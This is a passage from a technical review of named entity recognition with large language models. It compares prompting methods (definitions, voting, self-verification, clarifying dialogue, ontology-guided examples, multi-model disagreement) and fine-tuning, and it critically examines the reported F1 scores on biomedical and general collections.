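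Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, report a much larger advantage for a medical model. They tested models on 20 notes from a Lisbon hospital, which contained 149 gold mentions of eight entity types. MediAlbertina, a Portuguese medical model, reached an F1 of 0.430 under lenient matching, while four small Llama models scored between 0.096 and 0.123. The biggest difference was in recall, which was 65% for MediAlbertina and 7% to 9% for the Llama models.

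But MediAlbertina had also been fine-tuned for named entity recognition, while the Llama models had only instructions and two examples, and ran in compressed form on a laptop. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from medical knowledge and how much from training on the task. Elvas and Carvalho attribute the Llama models' failures mainly to returning too few names. But Llama 3.1 8B was also bad at choosing which names to return, since only about 13 of its 119 were right.

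An earlier study that they review comes closer to isolating the effect of medical knowledge. It fine-tuned MediAlbertina and the general Portuguese model it builds on for named entity recognition, and they scored 0.848 and 0.811. With both models trained on the task, learning from 2.6 million medical records added about 4 points, far less than the gap of 31 or more in the laptop comparison. MediAlbertina's score fell from 0.848 in this study to 0.430 in the later test, where the notes, labels and scoring were different but its medical vocabulary was the same.

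### How much is unfamiliarity with the task

The simplest version of the missing-training explanation is that models fail to produce the required format. Han and colleagues tested this by forcing models to output valid JSON and use only permitted labels. For the seven models that did not write out their reasoning first, this changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008, so formatting was not the problem.

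Practice at extraction involves more than format, and the evidence about the rest is mixed. In the international law texts, five examples raised F1 by 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 0.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Skura and colleagues conclude that the examples corrected a model's calibration (its sense of how much to mark and where to stop) and did not make up for a missing ability. Five sentences can't teach a model international law, so missing knowledge did not cause Sonnet's lower score without examples. Unwritten rules alone don't explain the result either, because no model knew the dataset's rules in advance and the examples should therefore have helped all of them by more similar amounts.

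Brinner and colleagues fine-tuned three models on German text, using 639 sentences from the European Parliament, labelled with the four basic types used in news, and 581 sentences about agriculture, labelled with types such as soil texture and crop variety. If the models mainly lacked specialist vocabulary, training should have helped more on agriculture. The average gain was 26 points on the parliamentary sentences and 27 on agriculture. The test sets were small, at 80 and 54 sentences, and the gains varied widely between models. But the similar averages fit the English results, where the gaps were also uneven and did not follow the subject of the text.

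### Labels that clash with a model's own categories

A model may mislabel a term it learned in training, even when it is given a definition of the label. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAM-NER* that this happens because the model also learned a set of categories in training. In their account, when a dataset's types divide entities differently, the model interprets the new definitions in terms of those categories and reverts to them. *GuideX* (2025) gives examples that fit this explanation. Models labelled scientists and politicians as "person", although the dataset had separate types for them, and labelled political parties as organisations.

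SAM-NER sorts each name into one of 14 broad categories before matching it to the dataset's definitions. Cai and colleagues tested it on CrossNER, which covers artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science. When they removed the matching step and trained the system to predict specific types directly, F1 fell by 4.5 points on politics, 9.7 on artificial intelligence and 11 to 12.6 on the other three.

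The drop shows that the procedure helps, but it is weak evidence for the cause. The change removed both the broad categories and the definitions, and Cai and colleagues did not measure the model's own categories. The full system averaged 66.3, only slightly above GuideX, which averaged 65.7 without the broad categories.

Unwritten rules can explain the same errors. A politician is also a person, so both labels are true, and choosing the more specific one requires a rule. An annotator who didn't know that rule might choose "person" too. The RareDis results also fit poorly with a clash of categories. A model stuck in its own categories should have ignored the textbook definition of a sign, but GPT-4o's answers changed when that definition was added. Definitions can fail, as they did for electrical tests in PrionNER, but a clash of categories is only one possible reason.

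### A diagnostic procedure for one's own data

The same comparisons work on a small scale, provided that the model, the scoring and the rest of the prompt stay the same throughout.

1. Label at least 100 documents and split them in half. Use the first half to read errors, write rules and draw examples. Calculate scores only on the second half, because rules written to fix particular errors will look too good on the documents that contain them.
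2. Run a basic prompt on both halves. From the first half, collect about 50 mentions that the model missed or gave the wrong type, and 50 that it got right.
3. Ask the model to define each of these terms, in a new conversation and without showing it the gold label. Ask once with the term alone and once with its sentence. "GSS" alone could also be the General Social Survey, a US opinion poll. Have an expert mark the answers without knowing which terms the model had missed.
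4. Add definitions of the terms the model got wrong to the prompt, and run it again on the first half to see whether it now finds them.
5. Remove those definitions, add the full annotation guidelines and score the second half. If the guidelines are long or intricate, use a model that reasons before answering.
6. Add labelled examples in three separate runs: some from an unrelated dataset, some drawn at random from the first half, and some chosen for their similarity to each test document. The unrelated ones show how extraction works without revealing this dataset's rules.

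| Result | Most likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| wrong definitions are much more common for missed terms | missing knowledge | missed terms may also be the ones with unusual labels |
| definitions are right for missed and found terms alike | missing training or unwritten rules | the model may know a term when asked but overlook it in a long text |
| guidelines bring a large gain in a few types | unwritten rules | guidelines also contain sample terms, which add vocabulary |
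| guidelines bring no gain | missing training or knowledge | the model may be unable to apply the rules, or they may be incomplete |
| unrelated examples help as much as similar ones | missing training | the basic prompt may have been unclear |
| only similar examples help | unwritten rules | the examples may contain the missed names |

Changes in F1 should be read separately for each entity type. In RareDis, the rules raised F1 by 11.5 points for rare diseases and lowered it by 3 for signs, and an average would have hidden both effects. Precision and recall are also worth checking, because a gain in recall from a rule about abbreviations is easy to interpret, but the same gain in F1 could come from the model returning fewer names.

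Small test sets limit what the procedure can detect. When Xi and colleagues compared two prompts on the same 208 documents, the improvement for signs was 0.030, with a margin of error of about ±0.025. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of documents, so with 50 documents it would be about ±0.05, and a gain of 0.04 could be due to chance.

The order of the steps matters too, because guidelines and examples give the model some of the same information. Suppose guidelines alone add 10 points, similar examples alone add 12, and the two together add 13. Then 9 of those points could come from either (10 + 12 − 13). If the guidelines are added first, they are credited with 10 points and the examples with 3. If the examples are added first, they are credited with 12 and the guidelines with 1. Testing each alone and both together shows the size of the overlap, but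 not what the model learned from it.

Fine-tuning results are even harder to interpret, because every labelled document exposes the model to the field's terms, the task and the rules at once. Training with meaningless labels can separate some of these effects, but it needs a labelled training set. With prompts alone, it is also hard to tell a clash of categories from a badly written guideline, since in both cases the prompt includes the rule and the model still gets the type wrong. The easier test is to rewrite the guideline and try again. Another is to give the guideline to a new annotator, and if they also misread it, the wording is probably at fault.

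## Improving results without labelled examples

The prompt is the natural place to start, because rewriting its guidelines takes little more than time. The other methods that need no labelled examples all require extra model calls to ask about each entity type separately, sample several answers, check each name or bring in more models. Researchers tested many of these methods on GPT-3.5, and the gains were usually smaller when they repeated a test on a newer model.

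### Definitions and exclusions

A good definition of an entity type specifies what to leave out. A prompt in *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) excludes job titles from person names but includes titles that mark caste, tribe or religion. A model could not infer that rule from the word "person" alone. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) describes definitions that range from "A human individual's name" to specifications with borderline cases and rules for distinguishing similar types.

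The source of a definition matters. Zhan and colleagues had a language model condense the official guidelines for CoNLL2003. They had no guidelines for GENIA, so they had a model write standard biomedical definitions. Such a definition repeats information about proteins that the model already contains and can't include what the GENIA annotators decided. The textbook definitions that Xi and colleagues tried on rare diseases had the same weakness.

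*OEMA* (Tao, Dong and Zhou, 2025) tested how much descriptions of the entity types help GPT-3.5 on two small clinical collections. Removing the descriptions lowered strict F1 by only 0.4 points on discharge summaries, where the types are medical problem, treatment and test. It lowered strict F1 by 6.5 points on vaccine safety reports, where the types include "nervous adverse event" and "other adverse event". Descriptions probably help most when a type's meaning is unclear from its name.

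Tao and colleagues also tested an earlier prompt design that adds annotation guidelines and warnings about common errors, and asks for the answer as HTML. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 was about 5 points higher on both collections than with a plain prompt. With GPT-3.5, F1 rose from 37.1 to 43.2 on the discharge summaries but fell from 32.7 to 30.3 on the vaccine reports, where precision rose from 36.4% to 44.7% and recall dropped from 29.6% to 23.0%. The HTML format may have contributed to this drop, but the pattern would also be consistent with a weaker model applying the exclusions too widely and leaving out real names.

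### All types at once or one at a time

Asking about one entity type at a time gives the model a simpler question. Xie and colleagues asked about the types in an order that the model proposed or, for the nuclear plant reports, that experts chose. F1 rose by an average of 9.2 points on two sets of plant reports and 3.8 points on five general collections.

The result did not hold up well. Wang and colleagues, in their study of CMAS, ran both prompts again on a later version of GPT-3.5 and different collections:

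| Collection | Text | All types at once | One type at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL2003 | news | 72.5 | 52.6 |
| WikiGold | Wikipedia | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| OntoNotes | general | 45.1 | 36.0 |
| GENIA | molecular biology | 43.5 | 34.0 |
| WNUT-17 | general | 40.1 | 42.4 |
| BioNLP11 | biomedical | 53.9 | 57.3 |

Asking about each type separately was worse on four of the six collections, by 9 to 20 points. The later model may have been better at handling several types at once, though the change of collections could also explain some of the difference.

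Asking about each entity type separately also prevents the model from making a useful comparison between types. A model that has to decide whether "quinacrine" is a disease before being asked about drugs has no better label to choose. In Xie and colleagues' error count for Chinese news, asking by type reduced the total number of errors, but it increased wrong types from 141 to 150 and missed mentions from 23 to 41, and led to more invented names.

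Asking about each entity type separately would take 113 questions per sentence for the Japanese case reports, which have 113 types. It is more sensible to ask for all types at once and try separate questions only for types the model misses.

### Sampling several answers and voting

A model that picks its tokens with some randomness gives a slightly different answer each time, and names that appear in more of the answers are more likely to be right. Xie and colleagues sampled five answers, kept every name that appeared in more than half of them, and then gave each name its most common type.

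Suppose all five answers to the constructed sentence include "quinacrine", three times as a drug and twice as a disease. Two include "patients" and one includes "kuru". A majority vote keeps "quinacrine" as a drug and removes the other two. But if two answers contain "variant CJD", two contain "CJD" and one contains neither, no string has a majority. The vote then drops the disease, although four of the five answers included it in some form.

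With a plain prompt, voting changed F1 by between −0.1 and +1.0 points on four collections. When Xie and colleagues asked the model about one entity type at a time, the effect was erratic. On one set of plant reports, voting raised F1 from 30.1 to about 32. On the other, voting after each question lowered it from 36.6 to 33.5, and voting on whole dialogues lowered it to 27.0. Voting helped more consistently when the prompt also contained a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The best such combination reached 42.0 on the second set of reports, but that is the highest of many combinations scored on the same test set, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

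The gains from voting are small because it filters out some occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more likely to be kept. If a spurious name has a 30% chance of appearing in each answer, independently of the others, it has a 16% chance of appearing in at least three of five. If its chance is 70% per answer, it has an 84% chance of reaching that majority. Voting also drops difficult names, since a real name with a 40% chance of appearing in each answer has only a 32% chance of winning a majority.

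Lowering the threshold to two votes out of five helps with such names. The same difficult name is then kept 66% of the time, but so is 47% of the spurious material that appears in 30% of answers. This trade-off may be worthwhile on specialist text, where omissions are often the largest group of errors, provided that somebody reviews the output. With either threshold, generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one.

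### Asking the model to verify each name

Wang and colleagues designed self-verification in GPT-NER to catch spurious mentions. After GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a location in a headline, a second prompt gave it the sentence and asked it to answer yes or no to whether "Hendrix" was a location entity. If the model answers no, GPT-NER removes the name. The second prompt can also include solved examples of the same kind of question.

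The paper's best-known result is that GPT-NER performs comparably to trained systems. On CoNLL2003, its F1 was 90.9, against 92.8 for a BERT model. But those scores depend on labelled data. The extraction prompt contained examples from the training set, and for the best scores Wang and colleagues used an extractor that was already fine-tuned for the task to find training sentences with similar words. This table shows how much the choice of examples contributed, and how little the verification did:

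| Examples in the extraction prompt | CoNLL2003 | CoNLL2003, verified | GENIA | GENIA, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random training sentences | 72.6 | 73.4 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| similar training sentences | 84.4 | 85.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| training sentences with similar words | 90.0 | 90.9 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

Some rows in the paper's tables are labelled "zero-shot", but only the yes-or-no question came without examples. The extraction prompt before it still included them, so none of these figures belongs in a comparison of zero-shot methods. Anyone who has the training set and the fine-tuned extractor could also just run the extractor.

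With the best examples, verification itself added less than 1 point on CoNLL2003 and less than 0.4 on GENIA. It added the most, 1.5 to 1.8 points, on CoNLL2003 and two other general collections when the examples were merely similar sentences. Oddly, recall often rose slightly too, although a step that only deletes names cannot raise it directly. Verification may have settled some cases in which the model had labelled the same words as two different types in response to separate prompts.

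Verification takes one extra question per extracted name, or about 22 for an abstract as dense as those in PrionNER. It cannot recover names the model missed, and it relies on the same judgement that produced the errors.

### Clarifying dialogue

An open question can be more useful than a yes-or-no check, because the answer may include information the model has but did not use. In *DE-NER*, Zhang and Liu (2026) build a dialogue from three model roles. The answering model first extracts names as usual. A questioner reads this draft and asks about an uncertain type, an unclear boundary or a possible omission. The answering model replies, and after two to four such rounds it extracts the names again with the dialogue as context.

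The first draft missed "Sp1" in one sentence from GENIA. The questioner asked about Sp1's biological role, the answer described it as a transcription factor, and the final list included it as a protein.

The questioner is a small model, Mistral-7B, that Zhang and Liu trained without gold labels. They ran the dialogue several times on each unlabelled sentence and used the majority vote as a stand-in for the right answer. They then trained the questioner to imitate the dialogue whose result came closest to it. The table gives the best F1 over different numbers of rounds where they tried several:

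| Collection | Answering model | No dialogue | Untrained questioner | Trained questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL2003 | GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| WikiGold | GPT-3.5 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| GENIA | GPT-3.5 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| CoNLL2003 | GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| CoNLL2003 | Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 48.6 | 25.6 |
| Restaurant queries | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1 | 40.0 | 42.4 |
| Restaurant queries | Qwen3-14B | 47.9 | 54.3 | 53.8 |

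On GENIA, the only specialist collection here, nearly all of the gain came from the dialogue itself, and training the questioner added 0.2 points. On CoNLL2003, there was almost no gain with GPT-4o-mini, which scored higher without a dialogue than GPT-3.5 did with one.

Zhang and Liu attribute the collapse with Mistral-7B to the small size of the answering model. That can't be the whole reason, since the untrained questioner raised the same model's score by 12 points. Two rounds of dialogue take six calls instead of one, and further rounds did not reliably help. The final prompt for GENIA also instructs the model to follow the GENIA annotation guidelines but doesn't include them. A model may have learned parts of a well-known public collection's guidelines in training, but it won't have learned a hospital's private guidelines.

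### Ontologies, retrieved knowledge and self-labelled examples

An ontology is a structured catalogue of concepts, such as SNOMED CT. One might expect a program to look up each candidate name in it. OEMA uses SNOMED CT differently, to choose examples that the model has labelled itself:

1. The model labels up to 500 unlabelled passages, with five answers and a vote for each.
2. For each new sentence, a search program finds the 12 most similar passages.
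3. GPT-3.5 marks which words in the sentence and the passages belong to SNOMED CT's top-level categories, such as clinical findings or procedures, and scores how useful each passage would be as an example.
4. The three best passages go into the final prompt, along with descriptions of the entity types.

In one test sentence, a patient has "pain in his right lower extremity". An earlier method, which chose self-labelled examples by overall similarity, split this into two medical problems, "pain" and "right lower extremity". OEMA's examples included "lower extremity edema" and "lower extremity cellulitis" as single mentions, and the model returned the whole phrase.

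| Model | Method | Discharge summaries | Vaccine reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | plain prompt | 37.1 | 32.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | self-labelled examples | 45.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | OEMA | 51.6 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | plain prompt | 58.0 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | self-labelled examples | 60.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | guidelines in the prompt | 63.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | OEMA | 64.7 | 56.9 |
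| BioClinicalBERT | fine-tuned | 78.5 | 66.8 |

Switching from GPT-3.5 to Gemini with a plain prompt improved results more than adding the full OEMA pipeline to GPT-3.5. With Gemini, OEMA scored 1.4 points higher than a prompt with guidelines on the discharge summaries. That test set has 284 gold mentions, and the recall figures imply that OEMA found 194 of them and the guidelines prompt found 190. Few practitioners would build a four-step pipeline to find four more mentions, although OEMA's lead on the vaccine reports was larger.

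Under lenient matching, OEMA with Gemini trailed the fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT by about 3 points on both collections. Under strict matching, the gaps were 14 and 10 points. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that OEMA can match BioClinicalBERT is therefore roughly right, but only for lenient matching.

Self-labelled examples can also do harm, because they may be irrelevant or repeat the model's mistakes. In the CMAS study, they lowered GPT-3.5's F1 on BioNLP11 from 53.9 to 45.0, and Llama 3 8B's on WNUT-17 from 34.9 to 22.4. One cause was that the search often chose examples containing none of the entity types in the test sentence, which was true of about 87% of the chosen examples on WNUT-17. CMAS has the model rate how helpful each example is before using it, and list words that hint at an entity type, as "member" and "teams" hint at a person. On GENIA, F1 was 45.7 with plain self-labelled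 examples, 48.4 with the hint words, and 50.0 with both the hint words and the ratings.

Retrieved knowledge can help a model choose an entity's type. *Handling Missing Entities in Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, IRRA. Kim and Yoon list its score on CrossNER as 65.7, and the SAM-NER paper lists 61.2 for a version without the added knowledge. If the two settings are otherwise the same, the knowledge adds about 4.5 points. CrossNER consists of Wikipedia text on subjects such as politicians and bands, which reference works cover well. But Xi and colleagues found that retrieved definitions made GPT-4o perform worse on rare diseases.

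### Broad categories as an intermediate step

SAM-NER uses its own catalogue of 14 broad categories, such as person, creative work and medicine. Cai and colleagues derived these from the entity types in many existing datasets and wrote a definition for each. The system works in three stages.

Two extractors first propose names. One was trained on carefully prepared instructions and proposes fewer names. The other was trained on automatically labelled text and finds more, but also returns words such as "data", "system" and "user". A rule then removes any single word that only the second extractor proposed. This raised F1 by 7.4 points on texts about artificial intelligence and by 2.7 to 4.2 points on the other four subjects. A classifier then assigns each name to one of the 14 categories. Finally, a language model picks one of the dataset's permitted types by comparing their definitions with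 that of the assigned category.

SAM-NER's average F1 of 66.3 on CrossNER is 3 points below the 69.3 that Kim and Yoon report for GPT-5 mini, which needs no extra stages. However, SAM-NER runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is an advantage where data must stay on site. Its extractors and classifier are fine-tuned on other labelled datasets, so it is zero-shot only in that it was not trained on CrossNER labels. The full system also took 2.5 times as long as a version that predicts the specific types directly.

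The 14 categories fit many specialist tasks poorly. "Medicine" covers DNA, RNA, proteins, cell lines, cell types, anatomy and diseases. All five types in GENIA fall into it, so the intermediate step could not help distinguish between them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can blur distinctions in specialised fields, and tested the system only on CrossNER.

### Combining several models

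Different models make different mistakes, so a vote among them should remove more errors than a vote among five answers from one model. Kim and Yoon used eight open-weight models from different developers, each with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to label 18 collections. A simple majority vote averaged 66.6, compared with 64.2 for GPT-5 mini.

Their own method, DiZiNER, uses the disagreements to improve the instructions. It imitates a pilot annotation, in which human annotators label the same texts, compare their results and clarify the guidelines. The method uses no labelled texts, but its starting prompt defines each entity type and gives positive and negative examples.

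1. All eight models label the same 25 texts.
2. A program converts their answers into B, I and O tags. It gives more weight to models that agree more with the others.
3. The program measures how much the models disagree on each token, flags the top 20% of tokens and merges neighbouring ones into longer stretches.
4. A supervisor model, GPT-5 mini, looks for patterns in these disagreements. It writes new rules for all the models and for particular ones, resolves conflicts between rules and puts them in order.
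5. The models label another set of texts with the new instructions, for up to five rounds.

One of the measures of disagreement is label conflict, which is one minus the sum of the squared vote shares:

label conflict = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the vote for each tag. For example, eight equally weighted models might disagree on the token "variant" in "variant CJD". Three tag it B-disease because they include it in the name, and five tag it O because they start the name at "CJD". The shares are 0.375 and 0.625, so the label conflict is 1 − (0.375² + 0.625²) = 0.469. This is the probability that two votes drawn at random, with replacement, differ. It would be 0 if all eight models agreed and 0.5 if they split evenly between two tags.

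A second measure uses only types and a third uses only boundaries, and the token's score is the highest of the three. The boundary measure is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that start a name at the token (a similar calculation covers tokens inside a name). For "variant" this is 4 × 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.94, so the token would very likely be among those that GPT-5 mini has to resolve.

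After the last round, the program ranks every combination of model and instructions by its agreement with the other models. The published score is the average of the top three. The finished system is therefore one small model with better instructions, which takes less compute to run than a vote among eight models.

The average F1 of 68.4 that Kim and Yoon report on 13 collections, against 62.3 for GPT-5 mini alone, is slightly too high. The 13 scores in their table average 67.2, which fits the gain of 5.0 points that they state elsewhere. The results vary widely:

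| Collection | GPT-5 mini | Majority vote of eight models | DiZiNER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BroadTwitter | 59.2 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| BC5CDR | 62.8 | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| BC4CHEMD | 63.7 | 71.6 | 79.5 |
| CoNLL2003 | 81.8 | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| FabNER | 29.5 | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| AnatEM | 59.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| OntoNotes | 63.8 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| BC2GM | 73.0 | 62.3 | 71.0 |
| ACE2005 | 54.0 | 22.1 | 45.0 |
| Average of all 18 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

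DiZiNER did worse than its supervisor on ACE2005, BC2GM, OntoNotes and, slightly, AnatEM. It made no difference on FabNER, the manufacturing collection. The simple vote beat DiZiNER on six of the 18 collections. The vote's score of 93.2 on CoNLL2003 is suspicious because it is higher than the 92.4 of a BERT model fine-tuned to follow that collection's odd rules. Some of the eight models may have seen the labels in training.

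The new rules mostly dealt with familiar problems. Kim and Yoon estimate that about 60% concerned entity boundaries, what counts as an entity, or the choice between types, although the figures in their table add up to about 74%. On BroadTwitter, for example, the refined instructions stopped a model from including the @ sign in a person's name.

A round cost $2.67, and five rounds at each of three settings cost about $40 per collection, far less than an expert would charge to label a few hundred documents. The user still has to state what the extraction is for. When Kim and Yoon removed this statement, average F1 on six collections fell from 77.6 to 71.9, a drop larger than the method's average gain over GPT-5 mini.

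Agreement between the models tracked F1 closely on several collections, so DiZiNER can choose a configuration without gold labels. But models can agree on the wrong answer. On ACE2005, where pronouns count as entity mentions, if every model misses "he", there is no disagreement for the supervisor to examine. When Kim and Yoon replaced the models' consensus with gold labels, F1 on ACE2005 rose by 10.5 points, though the average over all 18 collections rose by only 0.3.

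All eight labelling models can run on a hospital's or company's own computers, but the supervisor, GPT-5 mini, cannot, and it receives excerpts from the texts. Kim and Yoon tried three open-weight supervisors in its place on two parts of CrossNER. F1 was 5 to 6 points lower than with GPT-5 mini as supervisor on artificial intelligence and 2 to 4 points lower on literature, but still slightly higher than GPT-5 mini's score working alone.

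## Training a model on labelled examples

Fine-tuning usually helps far more than any of these prompting methods. It raised every model's F1 by at least 57 points on the Japanese case reports, and on rare diseases it put GPT-4o-mini ahead of the larger GPT-4o. The main drawback is the labelling it requires, so researchers have also tried training on labels from other collections or from another model.

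### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the model's parameters to lower the loss. The usual loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For example, the correct label for "CJD" in "variant CJD" is I-disease. If an encoder gives that label a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. For a model that writes its answer, p is the probability it gives to the next token of the gold answer.

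A model can learn unwritten rules from labelled examples, because the loss is high whenever it breaks one. Keloth, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing entity recognition in biomedicine via instruction tuning of large language models*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 7B on 22,484 sentences from three biomedical collections. Adding details from the annotation guidelines to the training prompts did not help (F1 fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points), apparently because the model had already learned those details from the examples.

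Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

B and A are thin matrices that share the small dimension r, and α sets the size of the correction. Zhan and colleagues used r = 256, which reduces the trainable numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from 16.8 million to 2.1 million. LoRA scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than full fine-tuning in all four of their comparisons.

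### Choosing a model to train

A small encoder requires the least computing power. PubMedBERT has 110 million parameters and can process small batches without a graphics card. It cannot output a name that is absent from the text, but it must be retrained for each new set of entity types.

A fine-tuned general-purpose model is about as accurate as PubMedBERT. The best Llama model from Keloth and colleagues scored 88.0 on diseases, 92.8 on chemicals and 83.4 on genes, against 87.3, 93.3 and 83.0 for PubMedBERT. GPT-4, given five random examples, scored 58.6, 81.1 and 49.4. One Llama model handled all three entity types, with only the type's name changed in the prompt, while PubMedBERT needed a separate model for each. A version of Llama with extra medical training did slightly worse than the general one on all three.

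Fine-tuning can also make a weak model less likely to make up values. In *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) extracted disability percentages and compensation amounts from court decisions. Llama 2 7B often made up values, even when the software always picked the most probable token, and fine-tuning substantially reduced this. Newer models may not need fine-tuning, since Llama 3 8B scored 76.6% without it, about as good as a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

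A general-purpose model can also be made to label words instead of writing them. But such a model reads from left to right, so when it reaches "GSS" it has not yet seen the words that follow. *Just Pass Twice* gives the model the text twice, so it can use the whole sentence when it labels the second copy.

Someone with no labelled examples for the task can use an extractor that others have trained on many collections, and name the entity types to look for. GLiNER-BioMed and IRRA, described below, are such extractors.

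### Eight models and five output formats

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families. They trained each model on four collections and in five output formats. The table gives the eight models' average F1 and the best score among the encoders they compared.

| Output format | CoNLL2003 | OntoNotes | ACE2005 | GENIA |
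|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence with brackets around names | 93.6 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.0 |
| sentence with XML tags around names | 93.4 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 78.9 |
| list grouped by type | 92.6 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 78.2 |
| list with occurrence numbers | 93.3 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 77.9 |
| list with character positions | 61.6 | 46.2 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| best encoder | 93.6 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 83.8 |

On news, the fine-tuned models matched the encoders. The best of them, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 93.9, but a 0.2-point lead from a single training run means little. On GENIA, the best fine-tuned model scored 79.7, 4 points below the encoder BERT-MRC. The other three encoders tested on GENIA scored between 80.3 and 80.8, only about a point above the fine-tuned model.

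Zhan and colleagues attribute the shortfall on GENIA to a lack of biomedical knowledge, but they did not test this. Keloth and colleagues found evidence against it, since a general Llama matched PubMedBERT on biomedical text. Nested names, which contain or lie inside another name, are at least as likely a cause. The eight models did worse on them on average, and the drop was larger on GENIA than on ACE2005, excluding the character-position format.

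Marking names inside the sentence suits a model that writes one token at a time. The model copies the text and decides at each word whether a name starts or ends there, so the copy shows each name's position. A list grouped by type makes the model go back to the start of the sentence for each type. Occurrence numbers require it to count repeats, which probably explains their poor result on ACE2005, where every "he" can be a mention.

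Character positions require much more counting. In the constructed sentence, "GSS" starts at character 43, counting from zero. The model processes tokens of varying length without direct access to their letters, so it would have to add up the lengths of everything before the name. Without the position requirement, the average F1 on GENIA rises from 34.8 to 77.1. Only 1% to 3% of the wrong positions were off by more than ten characters. A slightly wrong position is useless as a span, but it could still help a program choose between two occurrences of the same name that are far apart.

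A generative model need not take much more time or memory to train than an encoder. On one graphics card, Llama 3.1 8B trained on CoNLL2003 in 2.40 hours with peak memory of 27.9 gigabytes, while BERT-MRC took 2.31 hours and 21.6 gigabytes. The difference would be larger with a smaller encoder such as PubMedBERT, which is a third the size of BERT-MRC. The Llama and Qwen models that Zhan and colleagues checked could still do other tasks after training. Their scores changed by between −4.3 and +3.0 points on four general benchmarks and rose by 25 points or more on a reading test whose answers are often names.

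### Errors that remain after training

On CoNLL2003, neither the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B nor BERT-MRC produced any invented mentions or labels, but their other errors differed considerably. The table shows each error type's share of all errors. The figures in brackets are estimates of the number per 100 gold mentions, calculated from F1 in the same way as for the machine-made labels earlier.

| Error | Llama 3.1 8B | BERT-MRC |
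|---|---|---|
| missed mention | 13.7% (1.1) | 45.5% (4.3) |
| wrong type | 38.2% (2.9) | 29.0% (2.8) |
| spurious mention | 25.2% (1.9) | 11.1% (1.1) |
| boundary error | 22.9% (1.8) | 14.4% (1.4) |
| all errors | 100% (7.7) | 100% (9.5) |

Zhan and colleagues suggest that Llama's wrong types come from a conflict between what it learned before fine-tuning and the dataset's rules, as with "Permian". This is less convincing given the estimates that Llama and BERT-MRC gave the wrong type to almost the same number of names. Wrong types make up a larger share of Llama's errors mainly because it made fewer errors overall.

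The main difference is that Llama marks names more readily than BERT-MRC. It found "Marcello Cuttitta", an Italian player whom BERT-MRC missed. It also marked "Super 12", a rugby competition, as miscellaneous, though the gold annotation leaves it unmarked. Llama's prompt defines that type to include events, so the annotators may have overlooked the name.

### Replacing the labels with symbols

Memorised test labels could help a fine-tuned model too. Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing the four CoNLL2003 labels with the letters A to D and retraining the models. The prompt explained each letter in one version, while in the other the models had to work out the meanings from the training examples.

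F1 barely changed, by an average of −0.17 points with explanations and +0.01 without. On CleanCoNLL, the corrected version, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02. Users have to rebuild CleanCoNLL from the original files with a script, so its finished text is unlikely to have been in any model's training data.

The models clearly don't need familiar label names. Zhan and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models do not rely on memorised labels, but the test can't quite establish that. A model that had memorised "Albright" as a person could learn from the 14,041 training sentences that B stands for person, and still rely on what it had memorised. The similar results on CleanCoNLL have the same weakness, because most of its labels are unchanged from the original dataset. Their test with five examples and no fine-tuning is more informative. All eight models scored far below their fine-tuned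 versions, so whatever they remembered was not enough to do the task.

### Examples whose right answer is "none"

Training data can lead a model to name an entity even when the passage contains none of the requested type. *UniversalNER* (2023) describes an extractor trained on web passages that ChatGPT had labelled with whatever entity types it found. Such data lists only the types that are present, so a question about drugs appears only with a passage that contains a drug. The remedy is to add questions about absent types, with an empty list as the correct answer.

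The effect was large. Without these negative examples, the extractor's average F1 on seven unseen collections was 31.5. It rose to 47.7 when the absent types were drawn at random and to 53.4 when common types came up more often. *GLiNER* (2023), which used the same passages to train an encoder, separates precision from recall:

| Share of absent types in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
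| 0% | 49.3 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 62.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| 75% | 61.1 | 56.5 | 58.6 |

These figures imply about 60 wrong predictions per 100 gold mentions without negative examples and 36 when half the examples are negative, a reduction of 40%. Recall did not fall until the negative share reached 75%. The wrong predictions include boundary errors and wrong types as well as spurious mentions. GLiNER labels spans of the input, so the experiment does not measure how often models invent names.

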